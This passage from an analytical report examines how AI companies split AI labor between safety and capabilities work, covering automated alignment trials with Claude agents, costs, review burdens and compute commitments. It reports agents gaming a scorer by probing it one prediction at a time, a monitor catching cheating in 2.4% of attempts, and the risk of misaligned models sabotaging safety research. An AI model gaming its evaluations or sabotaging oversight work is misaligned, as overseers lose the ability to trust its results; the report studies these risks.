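- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each of these, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read what the others had found, proposed a training method and wrote it up. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program measured how far the method had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. It combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy the behavior of a stronger model.

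The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The effect on other abilities was less clear. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's scores in math, general knowledge or following instructions, but their tests could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

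For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours per idea. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the agents' lead was luck.

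The comparison also depends heavily on which human result is used. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods used the same basic technique, which trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question.

### How much extra searching helps

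Giving the agents more time or running more copies raises their scores, but a model's behavior may stop improving before the scores do. Chen and colleagues checked this with Petri, an automated audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented situations meant to provoke bad behavior and graded the responses from 1 (safe) to 10. For deception, a method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases the middle method did about as well as the winner, but with only four methods tested for each type of failure, the researchers couldn't tell whether the gains had stopped or only slowed.

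The choice of benchmarks mattered more. Agents given only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. A company that ran many more agents against one poor benchmark would get a better score, but possibly not a safer model. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which is still largely a job for people.

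Agents working in parallel also tend to duplicate each other. In the August trial, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique, and 95% of those for power seeking used another. Wen and colleagues got much better results by giving each agent a different direction to explore. In Chen and colleagues' trial this didn't help, because agents that started with five different human ideas soon converged. The parallelization penalty could therefore be severe for alignment research, even on problems with a clear metric.

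The trial closest to a company's real work used Claude Sonnet 5 agents to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agents tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the agents had optimized for the same audit that measured their success, and it covered only the ten failures in the study.

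### The price of an hour of alignment research

Chen and colleagues put the cost of inference at about $4 per agent-hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960, which would pay a human researcher for about 6.4 hours.

An exchange rate also requires an estimate of how much human work an agent-hour replaces. On the four failures where at least one human idea scored above zero without harming other abilities, the agents overtook the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average. If that is elapsed time for a team of five, the agents used 43 agent-hours. People spent at most 34 hours per failure on their ideas, which was all the time they had. By this crude comparison, an agent-hour replaces roughly one human-hour.

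At $2 per H100-hour, the calculation behind the table of researchers per chip then gives:

$2 ÷ $4 × 4 = 2 researcher-equivalents per H100e

This rate, which is based on the price customers pay, is well below Epoch's 15 and hundreds of times Greenblatt's 0.003. If Anthropic's own cost is about a seventh of that price, as the earlier comparison of prices and chip rental suggested for OpenAI, the rate rises to about 14, almost the same as Epoch's. The agreement is encouraging for people who expect plentiful AI labor, but it applies to only one kind of task. The rate also overstates the agents' advantage over humans, since a human researcher who could run experiments would probably have found better methods in the same hours.

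Wen and colleagues' earlier figure of $22 per agent-hour includes the chips for experiments. If inference cost about $4 of that, as in the later trial, experiments took four-fifths of the money. That weakens the case that alignment research needs little experiment compute. The models trained in that trial were tiny by current standards, but the agents had become so cheap that training the models still cost more than running the agents. A company that trained larger models would spend an even greater share on experiments.

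### Open-ended research questions

In all of these trials, the agents had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested what happens without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for inference and extra money for chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

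One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. This is close to alignment research. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables of data meets data unlike its training examples, which is ordinary machine learning. The authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1.

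The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of hours of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' judgment was much worse. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, unconvincing tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach.

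A larger inference budget wouldn't have helped, since neither agent spent even half of what it had. For work like this, the number of tokens a company can produce is a poor guide to how much research it will get. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, two questions are a small sample, the graders knew AI had written the papers, and companies have released stronger models since.

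The agents failed on the ordinary machine-learning question as badly as on the one about personas. This suggests that they struggle with open-ended research in general, so alignment research would gain less from AI labor than capabilities research only if more of it is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much is improving known metrics. If breakthroughs in capabilities also depend on open-ended research, AI labor may speed up both fields less than benchmark results suggest.

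### The cost of checking

People have to check AI research before they can rely on it, and their time belongs in the price of AI labor:

price of a useful human-hour of research = (AI cost + checking time × reviewer's wage) ÷ share of work that passes

By Chen and colleagues' figures, an hour's worth of research costs $4 from the AI and $150 from a person. If a person spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of the AI's work, the cost rises to $19. If half of the work is also unusable, each usable hour's worth costs $38. If checking takes half an hour instead, that cost rises to $158, and the company would do better to pay a person to do the research.

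For the open-ended papers, checking could easily cost more than the research. The agents used between a third and 41% of their $3,000, or about $1,100 each, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading such work in depth takes an expert days. Two eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $2,400. If one paper in ten were good, producing and checking all ten would cost $35,000 per good paper, and free AI labor would save only $11,000 of that.

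Checking also limits how many AI researchers a company can use. Suppose an alignment team has 50 people who do nothing but review AI work, and they spend six minutes on each hour's worth. They can review the output of 500 researcher-equivalents, which would run on 250 chips at two per H100e. Adding more chips would only lengthen the queue for review. Capabilities teams face the same limit, but they can leave more of the checking to automatic tests.

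Some alignment work also needs little human checking. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. In the August trial, AI monitors read the code and a program scored the results, so people didn't have to inspect every method. Similar checks for open-ended research would make AI labor much more valuable. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment are a possible start, but they rejected nearly everything. Because the two papers were bad, the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

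The formula counts only the errors that reviewers catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone, their research could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. More AI labor doesn't fix this. If reviewers miss a constant share of the errors, they accept more wrong results as AI labor increases.

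Deliberate cheating is easier to find as long as the agents reveal it in their reasoning. In the earlier trial, some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, which the researchers had not foreseen. In the August trial, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts produced a method the study reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that future models might reveal less in their reasoning.

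Capabilities researchers also accept wrong results, but they often find out when a new method fails to improve the next model. Alignment researchers may not find out, because a faulty test for deception can give the same reassuring result on a deceptive model as a working test would on an honest one.

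## How companies divide AI labor between safety and capabilities

AI agents can only help with alignment research if a company assigns them to it. The same agents could instead improve the next model or work for customers, which brings in money sooner. A company that moves many of them to safety work may also fall behind its competitors.

### What the companies plan

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems to help make later AI systems safe. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety program in 2024, said in an interview published in February 2026 by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that all three companies' public safety plans include this approach. She said some are more explicit than others about expecting a "crunch time", when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

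Cotra thinks crunch time could last only about a year before AI systems become vastly superhuman. During that year, a company following the plan would move much of its AI labor from capabilities research to aligning and controlling the next generation of models. That generation would then help align and control the one after it.

She is fairly optimistic about the idea itself, on some conditions. AI systems that can do useful research have to arrive at least six months or so before AI systems become too powerful to control, and they have to be good at safety research as well as capabilities research. The company also has to get reliable work from systems whose goals it isn't sure of. Checking everything would slow progress, but checking very little could let misaligned systems take over.

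Anthropic has already tried a small version of the plan with Claude agents, although each trial used at most a few dozen agents at a time and the company runs about 30,000. OpenAI said in February 2026 that alignment research needs to "keep pace" as AI systems become more capable, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But Cotra said the companies made no quantitative claims about how much of their AI or human labor would go to safety at that stage.

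### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that amount.

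The Superalignment team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which management reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra compute between budget meetings, but management routinely rejected the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, much the same problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to Claude agents. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

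Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. Once Sutskever stopped taking part, the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over its budget.

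Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike's public complaint supports the sources' account. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

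Even under the most generous reading, the team would have ended up with a small share of OpenAI's compute, because the 20% referred to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. AI 2027's compute forecast projects that a leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 6% of OpenAI's compute by July 2024, 1.7% by July 2025 and 0.5% by July 2026. The base would be larger if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not received, but it would still be fixed while the company's total compute grew. Growth also means that OpenAI could use a smaller share of its compute to meet the commitment by putting off most of it until the fourth year.

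OpenAI later described the promise differently. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked how the company would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, or what percentage it was dedicating if not 20%. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% over multiple years. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reported that Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

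Altman's version is easier to satisfy because "safety efforts" can include work OpenAI would have to do anyway, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT or testing a product before release. The original announcement was about research on controlling superhuman AI. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that by then OpenAI had also moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research division. The move may have helped those researchers by letting them work more closely with the people who build the models, but it also removed the only team whose budget anyone could compare with the promise.

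### How small the share could be

Cotra thinks that if the companies' plan fails, the most likely reason is that they never move much AI labor to safety. When crunch time comes, each company will be under great pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. A company with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might have the equivalent of only 100 working on safety.

That would still be four times the size of the Superalignment team, which had about 25 people, and might be more safety labor than the company had before. But it would be 0.1% of the total, and the other 99,900 could speed up the research that creates new safety problems. Cotra's numbers are only an illustration, since she didn't derive them from any company's plans.

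Cotra's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had expected her to say that the plan would most likely fail because alignment is too hard. She thought that was possible, and that misaligned systems might also do poor safety work on purpose. But she was reasonably hopeful that control techniques could get useful work out of early AI systems that do research. Wiblin suggested that a company might also spend the whole period debating whether to begin. Cotra agreed that large companies find sudden changes difficult.

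AI 2027's compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, estimates a higher but still low share for alignment, measured against a leading company's internal compute. Internal compute here means the compute used to run AI researchers and their experiments and to generate training data. The third and fourth rows of the table are calculated from his figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
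| Internal compute, share of total | 25% | 28% | 30% | 47% | 63% |
| Alignment, share of internal compute | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Alignment, share of total | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Alignment compute (H100e) | 3,000 | 11,000 | 36,000 | 99,000 | 280,000 |
| Monitoring, share of total | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Alignment's share of internal compute falls from 5% to 3%. Its share of the company's total compute still rises after 2026, because the company moves chips from customers and large training runs to internal work. Alignment compute grows about 90-fold over the period, and capabilities compute grows about 150-fold. A company could therefore truthfully report an enormous increase in its alignment research while the balance moved further toward capabilities.

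Dean gives reasons for most rows of his table but none for alignment's share. He also labels the final quarter "racing", so the 3% describes a company that hasn't slowed down to work on safety.

The 3% covers experiments and training data as well as AI labor. If alignment got 3% of the 300,000 AI researcher copies Dean projects for early 2027, it would have 9,000. At Cotra's 0.1%, it would have 300.

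### What monitoring costs

Dean counts monitoring separately. He assumes that a monitor checks half of a model's input and output and costs a tenth as much to run as that model, which adds 5% to the cost of inference. Monitoring makes AI labor safer to use, but researchers can't learn how to align the next model through monitoring alone.

In the last quarter of 2027, customers and AI researchers together use 19% of the company's compute, so by his rule monitoring should take about 1%, but his table gives 4%.

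OpenAI has since reported that monitoring takes much more compute than Dean's rule implies. Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. The company announced this in August, while its largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold over signs of misalignment. At that rate, a company that monitored all the inference in Dean's last quarter would use 3.8% of its compute for monitoring. Dean's 4% may therefore be about right, even though his rule doesn't produce it.

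The 20% is not equivalent to OpenAI's earlier promise of 20% for Superalignment. It applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, which Heath notes is not all of the company's internal inference. It is also used to oversee work that could be entirely capabilities research.

### What outsiders can see

Several commitments from late 2026 concern safety or the public good but don't set a share of compute. In September the heads of large technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), it encourages each company to monitor models during training, have an internal team make sure the controls work, hire an external auditor and appoint an independent committee to oversee that team. A company could do all of this while devoting almost no AI labor to alignment research.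 In October Anthropic committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund whose focus areas include the labor market.

Competition has also led companies to loosen earlier commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had revised its safety policy and would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model just because it didn't know how to make it safe.

OpenAI has disclosed its support for outside research, which is tiny next to its compute budget. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, bringing the fund's total to over £27 million ($34 million). By Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's 2026 compute spending, $7.5 million would pay for about 80 minutes of the company's compute, and 1% of the year's spending would be $500 million, about 15 times the whole fund.

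Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made an outside estimate of how much effort companies put into safety. It used a rough count of staff and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Headcounts become less informative as AI does more of the work, because ten people directing 10,000 agents could do far more safety research than a hundred people without any.

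*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collects the titles of companies' papers and blog posts, has a language model judge whether each is about safety, and estimates how the proportion changes over time. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a listing in an index of papers isn't the same as a post on a company's front page. Publication counts are also hard to translate into compute, because a paper that took a week on eight chips counts the same as one that took months on thousands. In addition, companies have good commercial reasons to publish their safety research and keep their best capabilities research secret.

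### What counts as safety research

Even a company that wanted to report its safety share honestly would have to decide what to count, because a lot of research makes a model both safer and more useful. At least three of the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' August trial are also product defects: inventing facts, obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and cheating on the tests for the code the model is writing. Better methods for supervising models can prevent deception, and can also provide the feedback that capabilities researchers need to train models on harder tasks.

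Suppose a company spends 2% of its internal compute on alignment research with no obvious commercial use, 6% on making its products more reliable and 4% on monitoring. Its safety share is 2%, 8% or 12%, depending on whether the definition covers only the first category, the first two or all three. The company could therefore raise its published figure from 2% to 12% without changing how it uses its compute.

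One could count only work that a company wouldn't do for commercial reasons. That fits the purpose of a commitment, which is to get research the market doesn't pay for. But nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done otherwise, and the rule would penalize safety researchers whenever their work turned out to be commercially useful. Counting by team is easier to audit, but a company can rename a team. Counting by topic could include too much, since almost any improvement in how a model follows instructions could pass as alignment.

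The total compute used to calculate alignment's share is also uncertain. In AI 2027, that share is 3%, but it is 1.9% if the total includes all of the company's compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it's debatable whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute should include the chips that cloud companies use to run their models for other customers. For Google DeepMind, Epoch isn't sure how much of the compute supports leading AI models rather than Google's other businesses.

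Even with a settled definition, a company can meet a target with its worst resources. If it gives the safety team the oldest fifth of its chips, and each has a quarter of the capacity of a newer chip, the team has 20% of the chips but only about 6% of the computing power. Measuring in H100e corrects for this, but not for a company that lets capabilities researchers use its newest model and makes safety researchers use the previous one.

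A company could avoid some arguments about what counts as safety work by publishing separate compute figures for alignment research, product reliability, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities, for example. Readers could then apply their own definitions. They would still have to trust that the company had sorted its work correctly, unless an outside auditor checked a sample.

### Raising the share over time

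Cotra would like companies to gradually increase the share of internal inference that goes to safety as their AI systems improve, so that crunch time doesn't require a huge jump. She thinks they have a much better chance if they follow some kind of schedule.

An early start matters because even fast growth in safety's share of AI labor takes time. A company that starts at 1% and doubles the share every six months needs a little over two years to reach 20%. If it starts at the beginning of a year-long crunch time, it reaches only 4% by the end.

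A company could schedule increases in safety's share of its AI labor by date or by what AI can do. Dates are easy to check, but the company may reach crunch time earlier than expected. Tying the share to capabilities solves this, although it gives the company a reason to understate how capable its systems are. A measure like Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26% of its research and development could trigger an increase, but Anthropic produces that estimate from its own records.

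Anthropic's public benefit fund has a rule of roughly this form. For every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, the fund can receive another 2% of the company's shares. But the board decides whether to make each transfer. A company that let its board decide whether to increase safety compute would have the same difficulty that the Superalignment team had with its quarterly budget.

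### Reporting how companies use their inference

Cotra would also like companies to report how they divide human labor, AI inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) between safety and capabilities, provided this can be done honestly and without bad incentives. These reports would let outsiders notice a decline in safety's share before crunch time is over. Companies already count inference to bill customers and allocate chips, so they should be able to label it by purpose, though imperfectly.

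Companies might refuse to publish these numbers because competitors could learn how they organize their research, or because the numbers could embarrass them. They raise similar objections to publishing other internal information, such as how fast their algorithms are improving. They could instead give the data to a third party that publishes only an industry total. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess which figures belong to which company.

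Companies would more easily accept reporting to a government in confidence, but Cotra thinks publication is better, because a small government office might not understand the data quickly enough or be able to persuade others to act on it. Publication would also let outside experts debate what the figures mean. It seems right for the safety share in particular, since that figure depends so much on how it is defined.

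If companies report their safety share, managers will have a reason to relabel work once investors, politicians or job candidates start using the figure to compare companies. The reported share could then rise every quarter without any change in the research.

### Reserving new models for safety work

A company could also reserve each new model for safety research during its first few weeks. Capabilities researchers would keep using the previous model, while agents running on the new one looked for its flaws, improved monitoring and worked on methods for its successor. If the company made a new model every four months, one month of safety-only use would be a quarter of the time each model is the company's best.

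This would give safety researchers the company's best AI labor, which a percentage of compute doesn't guarantee. It might also be easier to enforce, because an auditor could check who had access to the model during those weeks. It also resembles Cotra's view of slowing down, in which a company might make many small pauses and redirections instead of one complete stop.

But the company would be relying on a new model for safety research when it knew least about that model's behavior. If the model were secretly misaligned, this would be a good opportunity for sabotage. The company would need to test the model first, perhaps with the previous model's help, which would lengthen the delay. Companies also improve their models continually, so they would have to decide which changes were large enough to start a new period. A competitor that skipped the period would gain several weeks each time.

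### Laws and agreements between companies

Most of these measures shrink a company's lead if it adopts them alone. Wiblin suggested that governments could require companies to use most of their compute for safety work during crunch time, or at least forbid them from using most of it for AI that improves AI. Every company under the same government would then face the same limit.

Cotra objects that somebody would have to enforce the rule. Auditors might have to go from team to team, asking what each was working on and deciding whether it counted. That would take regulators with deep technical knowledge, and she doesn't think there are enough of them. A vague law would be worse than a voluntary promise in one respect, because a company that met the legal minimum on paper could claim it had done its share.

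Companies could instead agree among themselves on how much compute to spend on safety. Wiblin imagined a contract under which each company spends half of its compute on safety, so that none loses its relative position. A company with twice the compute of another would still have twice as much for capabilities. The agreement would work less well if important competitors stayed out, since they could catch up with the companies that signed.

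Cotra expects such a contract to run into serious antitrust problems because competitors would be agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products. Wiblin suggested an antitrust exemption or having a government coordinate the companies itself, and Cotra thought government coordination was possible.

The companies also might not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes tested each other's models for safety before release, so they can cooperate on limited projects. But in March 2026 Fortune questioned how much more cooperation to expect when their leaders get along so badly and compete so fiercely. Testing a rival's model is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up half of the compute a company uses for capabilities.

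### Buying AI labor from outside

Other organizations can also buy AI labor for alignment research, so the research doesn't have to depend entirely on what AI companies choose to do. Cotra proposed this for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where she worked at the time of the interview. She has since moved to METR, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

More than 80% of the organization's grant money went to salaries, Cotra said. She said that within a few years AI systems might do better work than most of the people the organization funds, and that most of the money should then go to inference, either through the companies' paid services or on rented chips. The organization already bought AI subscriptions and credits for many grantees. Cotra suggested accounting for this spending separately, checking regularly which kinds of research AI can do, and shifting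 grants toward those. If AI proved very good at mathematics, for example, funders could support more mathematical approaches to alignment.

How much labor this would buy depends on the hourly price and how much human work an agent-hour replaces. At the $4 per agent-hour in Chen and colleagues' trial, $1 billion buys 250 million hours, or 125,000 years of full-time work if an agent-hour replaces a human-hour. At $150 an hour, it buys about 3,300 years of human work. At Greenblatt's $3,000 an hour for the first top-expert AI researchers, it buys only about 170 years. A funder should therefore switch to AI early for work that models already do well and continue to pay people for the rest.

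The first obstacle is that AI companies may not sell their best models. A company with a long lead could keep its strongest system for its own research and release something only slightly better than its competitors' products. Cotra bets that this won't happen at the start of crunch time, because the leading companies will be close together and will need the revenue. She is much less sure about what happens later. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead can grow, and the leader then has less need to sell. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic already depended partly on models that the company hadn't released.

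The second obstacle is price. When an AI company sells compute to a safety funder, it can't use that compute to train a more powerful model. During crunch time, it may value that training so highly that few outsiders can afford to buy the compute.

Funders can partly protect themselves against rising compute prices. Cotra suggested owning chips that could be rented out in normal times and used for AI labor in crunch time, or investing in companies such as Nvidia, whose value should rise with the demand for compute. If the price of compute quadruples, a fund that kept all its money in cash can buy only a quarter as much compute as before. A fund that had put half its money into chips would still have about 63% of the compute it could originally have bought, counting both its chips and what it could buy with the remaining cash. But owning chips doesn't give a funder the right to run the best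 models on them, so it would also need agreements with the companies that made those models.

Another drawback of buying labor through a company's paid service is that the company could spend some of its markup on capabilities research. By the earlier comparison for OpenAI, customers pay about seven times what it costs to rent the chips, so roughly $150 million of $1 billion spent at those prices would pay for the chips. Renting chips and running a freely available model avoids this markup, if such a model is good enough for the work.

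Funders would also have to act much faster than they usually do. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee typically proposed a grant and persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior. Cotra said that a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor would probably need a different process. Wiblin thought he would hesitate, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left. Cotra added that AI might become excellent at technical safety research while it was still bad at grantmaking, in which case grantmakers would have little firsthand experience of how useful it had become.

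## How the division sets the pace of alignment research

A company that gives alignment 20% of its AI labor instead of 3% puts almost seven times as many AI researchers on the problem, but won't necessarily solve it seven times as fast. A simple model shows what the gain depends on. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the years it gives aren't forecasts.

Suppose alignment research advances at a pace proportional to:

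(H + s × q × N)^λ

H is the number of human alignment researchers, N is the company's AI labor measured in researcher-equivalents, and s is the safety share. q is the quality of the AI's alignment work compared with a person's, and λ is the parallelization penalty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated AI research, also adds human and AI labor and raises the sum to a power.

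If people alone would take 20 years to finish some alignment task, people and AI together take:

time = 20 years × [H ÷ (H + s × q × N)]^λ

Let H be 500 and N be 100,000, the size of the AI workforce in Cotra's example. The shares in the table are Cotra's pessimistic 0.1%, AI 2027's 3%, the 20% that OpenAI once promised, and the 50% in Wiblin's imagined contract. AI work is as good as human work (q = 1) except in the last column.

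| Safety share | AI labor on alignment | Years if λ = 1 | Years if λ = 0.37 | Years if λ = 0.37 and q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 8.3 |

If 3% of the company's AI workforce does alignment research, the number of alignment researchers grows from 500 to 3,500. This sevenfold increase makes the research seven times as fast if λ is 1, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.37. At the lower value, even the company's entire AI workforce would need 2.8 years to finish, about as long as 3% of it needs when λ is 1.

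### How well extra researchers work in parallel

An exponent of 0.37 means that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, a round figure that some forecasters have used as an example. This exponent is a pessimistic choice, because forecasters of AI research have treated 0.4 as close to the lowest value worth considering. The optimistic limit is 1, where researchers never duplicate each other's work.

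Experiments with small groups of agents give some support to the pessimists. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel scored 21% higher than one agent on a programming-contest problem, but no higher on a task about training a small language model. Final scores don't measure the pace of progress, but if they did, a 21% gain from four times the labor would imply a λ of about 0.14. Four agents are also far fewer than 20,000.

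Letting the agents communicate helped on only some tasks, and their progress still leveled off. One communicating team gained only 1.4% from 30 more proposals per agent. Teams did better when agents periodically discarded their working sessions and started again, which suggests that part of the penalty comes from how people organize the agents.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, fits a formula in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of the time they have. Each tenfold increase in agents then adds about the same amount to performance instead of multiplying it by the same factor, so λ would shrink as the workforce grew. But the researchers chose the formula because it has diminishing returns, so the fit is weak evidence that returns diminish in this way.

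A more basic objection is that no constant exponent can be right, because any λ above zero implies that enough researchers could finish the 20-year task in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

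Trammell proposes that the pace of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work and combine the results. Suppose the alignment field can use only 5,000 researchers at once. With λ at 0.37, a share of 4.5% reaches that ceiling and finishes the task in about eight and a half years, and a share of 50% takes just as long. The company would gain more by finding better ways to coordinate its agents than by adding more of them.

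It is unclear how high the ceiling is for AI researchers. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement over human teams, since new copies can start with everything their colleagues know and can share code and logs without training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says researchers have barely studied the question, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when the extra agents stop helping.

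A company can partly avoid the penalty by running faster AI researchers instead of more of them. In Dean's example for AI 2027, the same chips could run 440,000 copies, or 1,000 copies that each work 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.37, having 440 times fewer copies slows research by a factor of only 9.5, so with the 30-fold gain in speed, research is about three times as fast overall. This applies to work limited by thinking speed, since fast copies wait as long as slow ones for a training run to finish.

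### Quality, growth and steps that take a fixed time

The formula multiplies quality, q, by share. A company whose AI systems do alignment research a tenth as well as people needs 11 years at a 20% share, which is longer than a company with human-quality AI needs at 3%. Making the AI's alignment work ten times better has the same effect as raising the share tenfold, without taking labor from other work. The evidence on q is strongest for problems with a clear score. For conceptual work, q could be close to zero, or negative if the research misleads people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that even correct results could lead to an overconfident safety assessment if the agents combine them badly.

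The workforce would probably also grow while the task was under way. If recent trends continued, a company's spending would triple each year while the cost of the work fell fivefold, so N would grow 15-fold. If N grows more slowly, at tenfold a year, and λ is 0.37, the times for the four shares fall to 4.0, 2.7, 2.0 and 1.7 years. Raising the share from 3% to 20% then saves only eight months, compared with almost five years when the workforce stays the same size. But the capabilities workforce would grow at the same rate, so finishing the alignment task sooner doesn't necessarily mean finishing it before dangerous systems arrive.

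Some of the 20 years may be spent on steps that more labor can't shorten. Trammell points out that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one. If such steps take two years in total and λ is 1, the task takes 4.6 years at a 3% share, 2.4 at 20% and 2.2 at 50%. Going from 20% to 50% takes another 30% of the company's AI labor and saves three months. A company with long experiments to run would do better to start them before it has the AI labor for everything else.

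### The cost to capabilities research

Alignment research starts from such a small share that it can grow a lot without taking much from capabilities research. Raising its share from 3% to 20% leaves capabilities research with 80,000 researcher-equivalents instead of 97,000. With λ at 0.37, alignment research becomes 1.9 times as fast, and the part of capabilities progress that comes from AI labor slows by 7%. If half of all capabilities progress comes from growth in computing power, total capabilities progress slows by only about 3.5%. With λ at 1, alignment research becomes 5.9 times as fast, and the part of capabilities progress that comes from AI labor slows by 18%.

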